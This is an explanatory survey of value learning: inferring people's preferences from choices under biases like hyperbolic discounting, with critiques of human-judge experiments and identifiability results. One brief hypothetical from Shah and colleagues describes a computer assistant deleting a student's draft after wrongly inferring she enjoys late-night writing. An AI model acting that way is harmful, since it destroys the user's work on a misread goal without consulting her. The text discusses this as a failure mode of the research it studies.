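The second model also allows for Reward-myopic agents with different bounds C<sub>g</sub>. Its prior gives C<sub>g</sub> = 1 a probability of 0.4 and C<sub>g</sub> = 2 a probability of 0.2, and divides the rest equally between 3, 4, 6 and 10. The book presents the results as graphs. Applying the thresholds for exploration to its priors gives these averages:

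| Trials | Value of chocolate, Optimal model | Value of chocolate, Possibly Reward-myopic model | Expected C<sub>g</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 19.8 | 15.0 | 2.2 |

The second model's estimate of chocolate's value hardly changes as the horizon grows. Instead, its estimate of how far ahead the agent looks falls from an average of 3.1 in the prior to 2.2 with ten trials. An agent who looks one step ahead ignores the remaining trials, so adding more doesn't make its choice of chocolate more surprising. The estimate of chocolate's value stays well above the prior average because even this agent would have tried for champagne if chocolate were worth less than 6.

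The Optimal model's inferences become extreme when the horizon is long. From 45 trials onwards, the only value in the prior that fits is 25, so the model assigns probability 1 to the agent liking chocolate better than champagne. But the agent may like champagne twice as much as chocolate and not think far ahead. People choosing restaurants or television channels also often stay with what they know, and an observer who assumes they have weighed up every alternative for years to come will overestimate how much they like their usual choice.

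In one of the book's exercises, the observer allows for the agent being a hyperbolic discounter instead. With k = 2 and ten trials left, a Naive agent who values chocolate at between 7.8 and 9.5 takes chocolate today and plans to find out about the champagne tomorrow, then makes the same plan the next day. For any horizon of three trials or more, the observer can conclude only that chocolate is worth more than about 7.8. The minimum value inferred from the same choice is therefore 16.2, 6 or 7.8, depending on which weakness the observer allows for.

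### No true answer to compare with

These examples have no known right answer, because Alice and the student are invented and Evans and his co-authors made up the records of their behaviour, rather than observing people whose preferences they had measured some other way. They say in their slides that the examples are meant to show that ignoring biases leads to mistakes in simple, everyday situations, and they chose the situations to show this.

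In the chocolate problem, suppose the agent looks one step ahead and values chocolate at 10. With ten trials, the Optimal model estimates 19.8 and the more flexible model estimates 15.0, which is closer but still off by half the true value. Now suppose the agent plans perfectly and values chocolate at 18. He also takes the chocolate, so the estimates are the same, and the Optimal model is now closer. Allowing for a bias reduces accuracy when the person doesn't have it. Likewise, the Optimal model's prediction of 0.005 is better for a student who never cared about the essay and never writes it.

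These examples show that if people discount or plan as the programs describe, a model that assumes optimal planning can get their preferences badly wrong with great confidence. Whether the flexible models do better overall depends on how common these biases are, which the examples give no evidence about.

One way to score an inference method is to test it on simulated agents whose goals the experimenter has chosen. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models agents in which a fast, impulsive system competes with a slower, deliberate one, and the two may have different utilities or discount rates. Standard inference, which assumes a rational actor, can get these agents' goals wrong, while an algorithm adapted to the two systems infers them correctly. This supports the same conclusion with a different model of bias, but the adapted algorithm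 has the advantage of being designed for the kind of agent it is tested on.

Evans and colleagues argued that their model's inferences match those a sensible person would make from the same walks, then tested this by showing the walks to people.

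## Checking the inferences against human judges

Nobody can look up Alice's utility for a donut, and asking her wouldn't settle it. Evans and colleagues point out in their slides that people act on preferences they can't report as numbers, such as the ones behind a detailed holiday plan. They therefore compared the program's inferences with those of human judges. They assume that people are good at working out what others like in simple, familiar situations, such as choosing where to eat. If the judges and the program draw the same conclusions from the same walk, the program's conclusions are at least reasonable.

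Psychologists had already used this kind of comparison. Baker and colleagues, who proposed Bayesian inverse planning in 2009, wanted to explain how the judges reason, so a good model should make the same mistakes as the judges. Evans and colleagues want to know what the walker values, so a mistake shared by the program and the judges would be a failure, and the comparison couldn't reveal it.

### Rating ready-made explanations

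In Experiment 1, 120 people each saw either Alice turn off to D2 or Beth take the loop to the café. Each person had already seen two walks in which the same agent showed a preference for the café, and knew that the agent had accurate beliefs about the restaurants. They then rated four explanations for the new walk from 1 to 3 for plausibility. Evans and colleagues chose the four that came up most often in a pilot study, in which people wrote explanations in their own words.

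The judges rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for Alice and avoiding temptation as the best for Beth. The other explanations were that the agent wanted a change or simply preferred something, such as a donut or a long walk.

The alternatives explain less of what the subjects saw. Someone tired of the café might want a donut, but she would get it from D1, which is closer. The setup also favored temptation as an explanation. Subjects knew that the agent liked the café and that she knew the map, which removes most of the rival explanations the model considers. The main one left is random error, which the paper doesn't mention among the explanations it offered.

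Rating an explanation highly is also easier than thinking of it. The pilot partly answers this worry, because temptation could only have reached the top four if a good number of people thought of it unprompted. But Evans and colleagues don't report the model's predictions alongside the ratings. The experiment therefore shows that people find temptation a plausible reason for these walks. It doesn't show how closely the program matches their judgements.

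The judges considered whether the agent wanted a change, an explanation that the model can't represent. In the program, a restaurant has the same utility on every visit, so no agent can get bored with it.

### Explanations in people's own words

Experiment 2 gave less away. This time 31 people saw Alice's walk and 40 saw Beth's. They saw no earlier walks, and nobody told them whether the agent knew which places were open. In Alice's case the two donut shops could differ in quality, and in Beth's the noodle shop was closed. Each person wrote an explanation, and Evans and colleagues sorted the answers into four categories. They also translated each category into a condition on the model's parameters:

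| Explanation | Condition in the model |
|---|---|
| She doesn't know that D1 is open | Her probability that D1 is open is below 0.15 |
| She wrongly thinks the noodle shop is open | Her probability that it is open is above 0.85 |
| She likes D2 better than D1 | U(D2) > U(D1) |
| She gives in to temptation, or avoids it | She is Naive, or Sophisticated |

Few answers fell outside these four categories. The program scores each category by the probability that an agent who fits it would take the walk, then rescales the four scores so that they add up to 1.

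For both walks, the model and the subjects ranked the same three categories highest. False beliefs and plain preferences ranked above time inconsistency, again because time inconsistency produces these walks only within a narrow range of utilities.

A rough calculation shows how this works for Alice. Suppose an agent's utilities for the four places are drawn independently from the same range, distance barely matters to her, and she doesn't discount. If she knows what's open, there is a one in four chance that D2 is her favourite and she walks straight there, as Alice did. That chance rises to one in two if she prefers D2 to D1, or to one in three if she instead thinks D1 is closed, because D2 then only has to be the best of the remaining three. If she is Naive, the chance stays near one in four, raised slightly by agents who set out for the café but give in when they reach D2.

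The same count shows a weakness in the comparison. The model's score measures how well a category predicts the walk, but people who write an explanation are presumably also considering how common that kind of person is. If the prior for the agent's belief about D1 is uniform from 0 to 1, only 15 per cent of agents are sure enough that D1 is closed to meet the condition for the false belief, whereas half of all agents prefer D2 to D1. The preference predicts the walk 1.5 times as well as the false belief does, but after the walk it is five times as probable. Evans and colleagues compare the subjects' answers with how well each category predicts the walk, but the probability of each category after the walk seems closer to what people judge when they explain something.

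The cut-offs of 0.15 and 0.85 are also a modelling choice. Carla tries the noodle shop whenever she thinks it has more than a one-in-seven chance of being open. If she put the chance at 0.7, she would take the loop, and a subject would probably write that she thought the shop was open, but the model wouldn't count her in that category.

Agreement on three categories out of four is a loose match, too. Two random rankings of four items put the same item last a quarter of the time. For each walk, one category hardly applies, since a false belief about the noodle shop doesn't explain why Alice ate a donut, and a false belief about D1 doesn't explain why Beth took the loop. Almost any sensible account would rank that category last. The samples are also small. With 31 writers, the standard error of a category's share can be as large as 9 percentage points, so a modest gap between two categories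 could easily be due to chance.

In the experiment, people who saw a single walk came up with explanations based on false beliefs, preferences and temptation. Each of these corresponds to a parameter that the model infers. A model with only utilities and noise could not represent false beliefs or temptation.

### Twenty-seven people out of fifty

Experiment 3 tests preference inference most directly. Fifty people saw the three episodes in which the agent eats donuts twice and takes the loop to the café once, then judged which food she prefers. Evans and colleagues compare the 54 per cent who chose the café with the model's probability of 0.59, and conclude that most subjects, like the model, inferred that she prefers the café.

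The paper gives the 54 per cent a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 7 points. But for 50 yes-or-no answers, the standard error is

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 50) = 0.07

so 7 points is one standard error. A 95 per cent interval is about twice as wide, plus or minus 14 points, and runs from 40 to 68 per cent. If the subjects had all tossed coins, 27 or more of them would have chosen the café about one time in three.

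The printed interval, 47 to 61 per cent, would be right if there had been about 195 independent answers, or roughly four from each subject, but the paper describes only one question. Even that interval includes an even split. If the true share is 54 per cent, it would take about 600 people to show that it is a majority.

The experiment still counts against the simple theory that people infer preferences by counting choices. If they did, nearly everyone would have answered "donuts". Even at the bottom of the wider interval, 40 per cent of people didn't. But people who guessed would also have split about evenly, so the result doesn't show whether subjects saw through the temptation or found the record unclear.

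Comparing 54 per cent with 0.59 is also a problem, because the first is a share of people and the second is a single observer's confidence. An observer who is 59 per cent sure that the agent prefers the café, and who has to name one food, will name the café. If all 50 subjects had reasoned exactly as the model does, all 50 would have said "café". A split near 59 per cent could arise if people answer at random in proportion to their confidence, or if they disagree about how erratic the agent is, but the experiment tests neither idea. Asking each person how confident they were would have given a number to compare with the model's.

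Evans and colleagues didn't ask the subjects in Experiment 3 for their reasons. They infer that the subjects had temptation in mind because the trip to the café is the same as Beth's walk, and people in the first two experiments explained that walk as a way to avoid temptation. But when people explained the walk in their own words in Experiment 2, other explanations were more common than temptation. A subject in Experiment 3 could have reasoned that anyone who walks that far must really like the café, without thinking about donuts.

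The restaurants' names may also influence the human judges, who already know that donuts are tempting and that people eat at vegetarian cafés partly because they think they should. The model starts with the same prior for every restaurant and learns only from the walks. A version with neutral names would show whether human judges can also infer preferences from the walks alone.

### Closer tests on simpler choices

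Other experiments have compared people's inferences with inverse planning in more detail, mostly for choosers without biases. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) gave 85 students a set of 47 cards. Forty-three of them ranked cards showing someone's choice between bags of candy by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for candy X. The other 42 ranked choices between sets of electric shocks by how well the chooser seemed to tolerate shock X.

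The model uses the same softmax rule as the lunch example. In a simplified version, each candy is worth 1 or 2, with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the expected value of X is 1.40 before any choice. If someone takes X instead of A, it rises to 1.51. If she takes X when both A and B are available, it rises to 1.56, because she has passed up B as well. If she takes a bag containing X and A over a bag with only B, it rises only to 1.45, because she may have wanted A or just more candy.

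The rank correlation between the model and the students' average ranking was 0.98 for candies and 0.90 for shocks, and Jern and colleagues didn't fit any parameters to the students' answers. They also tested a simpler model that used only how likely the choice would be if X were the person's favourite, and its correlation for candies was −0.51. The simpler model ignores how likely the choice would have been anyway, so it treats picking X as strong evidence that X is the favourite even when X is the only option.

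These results are far stronger than those of the 2016 experiments, but they address a simpler question, because the choices happen in one step and nobody is tempted or mistaken. Also, 21 of the 39 people in the shock group were better described by a single surface feature of the choices, such as the number of shocks on offer, though the feature differed from person to person. Averages can hide that individual judges are doing something simpler than Bayesian inference.

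Agreement with judges also leaves much of the planner undetermined. Jern and colleagues replaced softmax with two other rules for turning utilities into choices, and the correlations with human rankings for candies were 0.97 and 0.96, so the rankings couldn't be used to identify the right rule. If data this clean can't separate three rules for a single choice, 50 answers about three walks won't reveal much about the shape of a discount curve.

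A smaller experiment by the same group supports one assumption of the programs, that people expect choices to be noisy. Thirty people compared pairs of choosers. In some pairs, the choosers differed only in how often they had made the same choice. If choosers never made random errors, a repeated choice would add no information. Participants treated the repetition as extra evidence of a preference, as softmax predicts.

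In *Learning Structured Preferences*, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum compared a utility model with simple rules of thumb. The 480 participants read about people choosing between bundles, such as four days on the beach and two on a cruise, or three on the beach and four on a cruise. Then they recommended a new bundle to the same people. In some scenarios the two goods worked only together, like bicycle frames and wheels, and in others either one was enough.

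Participants treated goods that work only together differently from other goods. But the rules of thumb often matched their answers as well as the utility model did. One rule picks the bundle with the most of the preferred good, and another picks the bundle whose proportions are closest to those of the earlier choice. In one scenario with goods that work together, the proportion rule correlated at 0.94 with people's answers, and the utility model for such goods at 0.86. The 2016 paper compares its model only with one that lacks time inconsistency, and not with rules of thumb such as "the longest walk shows the strongest preference", which might do about as well on three walks.

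Baker and colleagues ran three experiments with animated agents moving through mazes. People judged the agent's goal while it was still moving, judged it afterwards, or predicted what it would do next. The planner is a softmax agent that loses a little utility with each step. The models differ in the kinds of goals they allow, and one lets the agent change its goal on the way. They introduce this idea with a woman who walks down the street, stops, and runs back the other way. She may be behaving erratically or have changed her mind.

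Alice could also have changed her mind, really wanting the café when she set out and a donut when she reached D2, with no bias involved. The programs of Evans and colleagues hold her utilities fixed, so they have to describe the switch as discounting, noise or a false belief. Whether she lapsed or changed her mind determines whether her choice of the donut is evidence of what she values, but a modeller can't tell which the judges had in mind if they rate only the explanations offered.

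### Judging agents that make mistakes

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) modeled agents as probabilistic programs that can make mistakes in their goals, plans or actions. An agent may briefly aim for something similar to its real goal, plan only a few steps ahead before acting, or make a move it didn't intend.

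In the first experiment, an agent in a maze tries to reach one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one puzzle the agent wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. It uses a key on the first door without collecting the other keys and gets stuck at the second. People recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though it could no longer reach it. Inferences based on a softmax planner shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one still within reach, because they assume that the agent has thought everything through.

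In the second experiment, agents stacked lettered blocks to spell a word. When one agent built "paer", people inferred that it was trying to spell "pear". The softmax planner gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

| | Maze with gems | Lettered blocks |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 18 | 27 |
| Correlation with judges, full model | 0.87 | 0.86 |
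| People who noticed a mistake when there was one | 81% | 70% |

Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's parameters to fit the same judgements they used to score it, which inflates every model's score. They checked other parameter settings, and the full model still outperformed the softmax planner in nearly all of them. The best α for the softmax planner in the maze was 0.125, the lowest value they tried. Like the Optimal model applied to the student who writes her essay on the last day, the softmax planner could account for systematic mistakes only by treating the agent as close to random.

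Noise explained some mistakes well enough. In the blocks task, the softmax planner did well even when agents planned badly, probably because those agents had to undo only one or two moves. Similarly, an observer who explains everything by noise may infer a biased person's preferences almost as accurately when she quickly corrects herself, but less accurately when she can't undo the lapse, as when Alice has already eaten.

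The design improves on the 2016 experiments in two ways. Judges could select several goals if they seemed equally likely, so their answers recorded uncertainty. They also earned money according to the probability they gave to the true goal, which the researchers knew because they had designed the agents. But judges were therefore paid to guess what the designers had in mind, whereas a real person who locks herself out may have goals that no designer chose.

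When asked about mistakes, 30 per cent of the people watching the blocks didn't notice one that was there, and people correctly identified slips of action only 20 per cent of the time. Their judgements about goals were still good, and Alanqary and colleagues conclude that people can allow for a mistake without consciously recognising it. If the same is true of temptation, the written explanations in Experiment 2 could understate how much people take it into account.

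They also leave open which human weaknesses observers understand intuitively, and mention time inconsistency as one that others have modelled. Their own agents don't discount, so their results don't show that people can spot a hyperbolic discounter.

### How well judges understand self-control

Research on how people think about self-control gives some reason to doubt the judges. *Use and misuse of the self-control concept in the public sphere* reviews evidence that people recognise self-control mainly when it takes effort. They feel prouder of a healthy meal when choosing it meant resisting something delicious. Yet studies find that avoiding temptation works at least as well as resisting it.

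Beth avoids temptation by taking a detour that keeps her too far from D2 to need willpower. If lay judges look for visible struggle, they may not see the detour as self-control, and so may miss what they could infer from it about her discount rate and her liking for the café. That would fit the results, since people rated avoiding temptation highly as an explanation when Experiment 1 offered it, but wrote it less often than other explanations in Experiment 2. A simpler possibility is that other explanations fit a wider range of people, which would produce the same pattern.

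*What's inside is all that counts* uses a design that could separate the two. Participants read about several students whose friends are going out the night before a big test. Each student stays in by a different method. One keeps resisting the urge to go, and another reminds herself how loud the bar is. Someone could run the restaurant walks the same way, telling judges outright that Beth goes around to avoid the donuts and asking how much she likes the café. If their answers then matched the model's, the disagreement in Experiment 2 would be about which explanation comes to mind, and otherwise it would be about what avoidance implies.

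*Model based planners reflect on their model-free propensities* mentions a finding that people predicting someone's behaviour take account of that person's habits and of conflicts between those habits and the person's goals. A judge needs this sort of reasoning for Fred, whose smoking is partly habit, though predicting that he will smoke is easier than working out how much he wants to stop.

Judges' own tastes can also affect their inferences. Jern and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Orhun and Urminsky, who found that people's attitudes towards political candidates influenced their guesses about other people's attitudes, even when those people had voted differently. Someone who loves donuts may find it harder to believe that Alice would rather have gone to the café. Averaging over many judges removes the effect of individual tastes, but not of tastes that most of them share.

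Agreement between the model's inferences and human judgments is limited evidence that the inferences are correct, because the people who write the programs have the same everyday ideas about temptation as the people who judge the walks. A modeller who thinks that donuts lure people off course will build a planner in which they do, and judges who think so too will approve of its conclusions. If Alice in fact goes to D2 because she likes the person behind the counter, the modeller and the judges will agree on the wrong explanation.

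Evans and colleagues recognised the problem and listed alternatives to human judgement as one of two priorities for further work. One alternative is to use simulated agents. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning (2025)* infers the attentional strategies of trained driving programs in traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, without human judges. A researcher can in principle check the inferred bias against the artificial driver's actual bias. However, an artificial driver has only the biases its designers thought of.

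The other alternative is to get more evidence from the chooser. A researcher could ask Alice on some mornings to order her dinner for that evening, at no extra charge, and let her walk on other days. If she regularly orders from the café in the morning but stops at D2 on foot, that would be evidence of temptation that doesn't depend on what bystanders think of her walk. The orders would also help distinguish temptation from a taste for D2's donuts, which would show up in both records. They wouldn't show whether Alice knows her own values better in the morning or in the evening.

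## When bias and preference cannot be told apart

An observer can misjudge Fred for two different reasons. Several explanations may fit his behaviour equally well, so her choice among them depends on her prior. Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability. Or the explanations she considers may not include the true one, so she settles on the best of the wrong ones. This is called misspecification.

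More data of the same kind won't help her in either case. If two explanations predict exactly the same choices, their odds stay at the prior odds even after a thousand observations. If the true explanation is missing, she becomes surer of a false one with more observations. Fred wants to quit, but under the softmax model with α = 1, a week in which he smoked on six days gave odds of 148 to 1 that he values smoking more than abstaining. Four such weeks give odds of about 485 million to 1.

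### Any behaviour fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which corresponds to U, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer wants to recover both parts, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume she already knows the environment and what the person would do in every state.

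An observer can't tell Fred's biases from his preferences from his behaviour alone, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. Fred may therefore value nothing and have a planner that makes him smoke regardless. He may instead get a reward of 1 for whatever he does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and always take the largest immediate reward. In that case he is perfectly rational and wants his cigarettes, his nicotine patches and his failed attempts to quit. He may also get −1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, and always take the smallest immediate reward.

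Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out these three, though most people would reject them as contrived. The complexity of an explanation here is the length of the shortest program that writes it down. Any correct explanation of Fred lets you compute his behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each of the three contrived explanations consists of a description of his behaviour plus a few lines of code, so no explanation, including the true one, can be much shorter.

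They also conjecture that the true explanation is longer, because it has to record how strong each bias is and when it applies. They support this with the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality. The argument doesn't depend on the conjecture, since simplicity can't identify the true explanation if another is equally simple.

The least contrived and most troubling rival explanation reverses the sign of every reward in the true one and has the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it is given. It predicts identical behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer. In the lunch example, this means allowing for a perverse eater with α = −1, who tends to pick the food she likes less. If the observer thinks perverse and ordinary eaters are equally common, the probability that the woman prefers donuts stays at 0.5 however many donuts she eats. If the observer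 thinks 5 per cent of eaters are perverse, the three lunches give a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.73, and a thousand donuts in a row raise it only to 0.95, a limit set entirely by the prior.

The result has a loophole, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation of Fred is a single character, but that would only hide the missing assumption in the language. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict themselves to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write, and they admit that "reasonable" has no settled definition. They also consider measures that penalise slow programs, and find that these do not rule out contrived explanations either.

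Evans and colleagues' observer doesn't consider such explanations, because its family of agents excludes them. α is never negative, so no agent seeks what it dislikes. An agent that ignores its utilities has α = 0 and chooses at random, so it wouldn't smoke every day. Utilities belong to outcomes, such as a cigarette or a donut, rather than to each act in each situation, so a single set of values has to account for both Fred's smoking and his patches.

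No record of behaviour could confirm these restrictions. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions because they determine what counts as a mistake. They think an observer should rely on some of them, and hope that a few, combined with enough data, will be sufficient. They point out that people must already share some, since people often agree about who is being irrational.

People don't share all of these assumptions, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite one in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So a modeller in one place may write a planner, and a prior over its biases, that a modeller elsewhere would find odd.

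One way to tell bias and preference apart is to look at more than behaviour. In an example from their appendix, a poker player holds a very strong hand, but her opponent is betting with great confidence. She stays in, perhaps because she wants the money and expects her cards to win, or perhaps because she wants to flatter him by losing and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites in that hand, but both lead to the same move. Someone who could follow her reasoning would know which goal she had, because she would be studying her cards if she wanted to win and her opponent if she wanted to lose.

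### The same choices from different utilities

Even an observer who accepts the restrictions and knows the bias exactly, including the value of k, may be unable to recover the utilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved this for softmax agents with any discount curve that isn't exponential.

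They consider Naive and Sophisticated agents and a resolute agent, which sticks to the plan it made at the start. The programmer who mistakenly counted delays from the first day of the essay problem had written a resolute agent. In their example, joining a gym has utility −1, a workout one step later has utility −16, and the benefits a step after that have utility 30. With k = 1, the whole sequence is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, but once the agent has joined, the workout and its benefits are worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. The resolute agent joins and exercises, the Naive agent joins but doesn't exercise, and the Sophisticated agent never joins because it foresees that it wouldn't exercise.

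It is therefore hard to infer how much someone who never joins values exercise. The benefits must be worth less than 27 to her if she is Naive, but could be worth anything up to 32 if she is Sophisticated. Without discounting, exercise is worthwhile whenever the benefits exceed 17, so she may not care about exercise or may care about it a good deal.

In that case it would help to know which type she is. The next case remains ambiguous even when the observer knows that. Someone with k = 2 can have a donut today or a good dinner tomorrow. Here are two utility functions she might have:

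| Donut | Dinner | Advantage of the donut, choosing today | Advantage of the donut, choosing a day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 4 − 9/3 = 1 | 4/3 − 9/5 = −0.47 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1/3 − 0 = 0.33 |

In the first row she values the dinner more but gives in to temptation. In the second she likes donuts and places no value on the dinner. When she chooses on the day, the donut leads by exactly 1 in both rows, so with α = 1 she picks it 73 per cent of the time under either utility function. Observing more of these choices would not help the observer tell which one is right.

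Skalse and Abate construct such pairs by adding any number x to the immediate option and x divided by the discount weight to the delayed one. Here the weight is 1/3 and x = −3, so the second row has 3 less for the donut and 9 less for the dinner than the first. After discounting, both options have lost 3, and the choice is unchanged because softmax depends only on differences between the values of the options. More generally, adding the same amount to the value of every action in a state doesn't change the behaviour. The amount can differ between states, and Skalse and Abate show that for every such set of amounts, some utility function produces those changes in value.

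This matters when the utilities are used for advice. Suppose an adviser works out what the woman would choose if she didn't discount. The answer is the dinner under the first utility function and the donut under the second. One of the paper's theorems shows that if the discount curve used for the advice differs from the person's own at any delay that can occur, some environment leaves this kind of ambiguity, whatever the true utilities are. Another shows that if the curves differ at a delay of one step, the ambiguity appears in nearly every environment. Both results hold even if the observer has unlimited data.

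The theorems allow a utility for any action in any state, however, and they don't rule out learning from a second environment. If the same woman also makes the choice a day ahead, the last column of the table applies. With α = 1 she picks the donut 39 per cent of the time under the first utility function and 58 per cent under the second. The two choice rates together determine both utilities. The rate on the day implies that the donut is worth 1 plus a third of the dinner, the rate a day ahead gives a second equation, and the only solution is 4 for the donut and 9 for the dinner.

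That calculation assumes that the donut is worth the same whenever she chooses it. Evans and colleagues make the same assumption about their restaurants, which is why we can learn more from a walk than from a single choice. Alice chooses several times as she walks, at different distances from the same donut. Those choices still weren't enough to separate the café's utility from k, and the two rose together in the restaurant posterior.

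### When the true explanation is missing

Assuming too much causes a different problem. In an essay in the AI Alignment Forum's value learning series, Steinhardt and Evans describe how an observer with a wrong model of someone's situation can reach strange conclusions about their values. Their examples concern what the person can do, what they know and what they are planning.

An observer who wrongly thinks someone could have taken an action may conclude that they strongly dislike it. For example, an observer who wrongly believes that Fred's pharmacy sells an effective treatment will take his failure to buy it as a sign that he is happy to smoke. It can also be unclear what counts as an action. In one example, a video shows someone attacking an airline pilot, who hits back by reflex. A program that classifies the blow as a choice will try to infer a value behind it, and it can't determine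 from the video that there was none.

Carla's walk to the closed noodle shop showed what happens when the observer is wrong about what someone knows. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may believe in it, she may have picked up the wrong packet, or she may want the side effects, and each possibility implies something different about her preferences. Someone who keeps forgetting her passwords is even harder to interpret, because an observer who models her as a planner that never forgets may infer that she enjoys resetting them.

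Long-term plans can also make preferences hard to infer. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. An observer who understands her goal could predict all 100 days correctly, but small errors in his account of how the task leads to the goal may make his predictions less accurate overall.

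The errors can be small. Suppose the first observer gives each boring day a probability of 0.99, which leaves 0.01 for what happens on day 100. The second observer understands the goal but expects the person to skip the work now and then. If he expects her to skip more than about one day in eighteen, he gives the full record a lower probability than the first observer does, and Bayes' rule will favour the theory that she loves being bored. This mistake matters as soon as her circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the first observer predicts that she won't take it.

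Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is richer than this. Someone who studies for an exam chooses topics, checks past papers and stops when it's over, and a model that includes the exam should predict these details better. They find this objection reasonable but warn against relying on it. For example, linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet for years the models that best predicted the next word did not use that structure.

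The available records often make bias and preference harder to tell apart. Many companies hold short snapshots of many people, but a plan or a preference reversal only shows up when you follow one person over time. If a university knows only that a tenth of its students worked on their essays yesterday, it can't tell steady workers from procrastinators working at the last minute. Even companies that follow individuals see only part of their lives. They may record that a student read course notes every evening, but not the exam or job that the reading led to.

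Adding a bias to the planner doesn't separate bias from preference if it's the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She underestimated the work, but an observer who can only explain lapses by hyperbolic discounting may conclude that she enjoys writing late at night. Shah and colleagues imagine a computer assistant that deletes her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

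The hardest of Steinhardt and Evans's cases is Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone, perhaps because he denies the health effects or expects to relapse anyway. The theory that he values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in many imagined situations as well as in the real one. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard methods would get Bob's values wrong even with unlimited data from random experiments. People who know about addiction judge him differently, but find it hard to formalise that knowledge. One suggestion is to give more weight to choices people make after long reflection or advice, though Steinhardt and Evans say that nobody has yet turned this into a practical and safe algorithm.

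### Learning the bias instead of writing it down

To avoid specifying the wrong bias by hand, a program might learn the bias from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by replacing the hand-written planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and gives a probability for each move. The network's layers imitate the step-by-step calculation that `value` performs, but training determines the details. The same training method can also hold the planner fixed and adjust the rewards until the network predicts the observed moves.

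The tests used simulated agents that moved around small maps with good and bad squares, where a move sometimes slipped sideways. Some agents were Naive or Sophisticated discounters, and some planned only a few steps ahead. Others misjudged the risk of slipping. Overconfident agents took the shortest route past a dangerous area, while underconfident agents made long detours to avoid dangers they were unlikely to meet.

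A network flexible enough to represent almost any planner could learn that the agent is trying to do as badly as possible, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies directly to it. Shah and colleagues therefore had to assume that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also needed one of two further assumptions. One was that the agent is close to optimal, in which case they pushed the network towards optimal planning. The other was that the observer already knows the agent's rewards in some of the tasks, in which case the network learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the rewards in the others.

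Shah and colleagues found that a learned planner could give better estimates of the rewards than a wrong assumption about the bias. But a network plans less accurately than an exact program, and this loss of accuracy far outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, even when the observer knew some of the rewards. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality usually gave better estimates. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a method would need something between a fully learned planner and a fixed list of biases. The programs of Evans and colleagues are one such compromise, since they specify the form of each bias and infer its strength.

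That result came from the networks of 2019, and Shah and colleagues expected the approach to improve as networks did. But better networks would still need the added assumptions. The most practical of these seems to be that the rewards in some tasks are known, since an experimenter can pay people to play a game and then study how they plan. Its weak point is the assumption that people plan the same way elsewhere, since someone who plans carefully for money in a laboratory may plan badly on the way to dinner.

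### Choices that give more away

An observer can also look for situations in which people with different values behave differently. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) showed that uncertainty can create such situations. In its example, a doctor must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The loss is c for treating a patient who isn't having one and 1 − c for not treating a patient who is. A doctor who minimises the expected loss treats a patient whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c.

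If the tests were always conclusive, every probability would be 0 or 1, all doctors would make the same decisions, and any c would fit those decisions. With doubtful cases, the observer can see where the doctor's decisions switch. The number of decisions she needs to find c to within ε is proportional to 1/(p<sub>c</sub>ε), where p<sub>c</sub> measures how many cases have probabilities near c. So she needs twice as many decisions to halve the error, and ten times as many if borderline cases are a tenth as common.

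The observer can infer Carla's preferences in the same way. If she knows that the noodle shop is open, she will go there as long as noodles are worth more than 1.8 to her, so the observer learns little from her walk. Suppose the observer sees her on several nights, with a different chance each night that the shop is open. If she tries the shop at 20 per cent but not at 10 per cent, noodles must be worth between 2.6 and 3.6 to her.

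Laidlaw and Russell also allow for some mistakes. A doctor may ignore part of the patient's record and do the best she can with the rest. Given enough decisions, the observer can still recover c exactly if he knows which part she ignores, or if the possible ways of deciding satisfy a smoothness condition. This is more encouraging than the theorems about discounting, but it covers only single yes-or-no decisions, and it requires the observer to know the true probabilities and the doctor to choose the best rule available to her. The method fails when people have false beliefs. If Carla thought the shop was twice as likely to be open as the observer did, the same walks would mean that noodles were worth between 2.1 and 2.6 to her.

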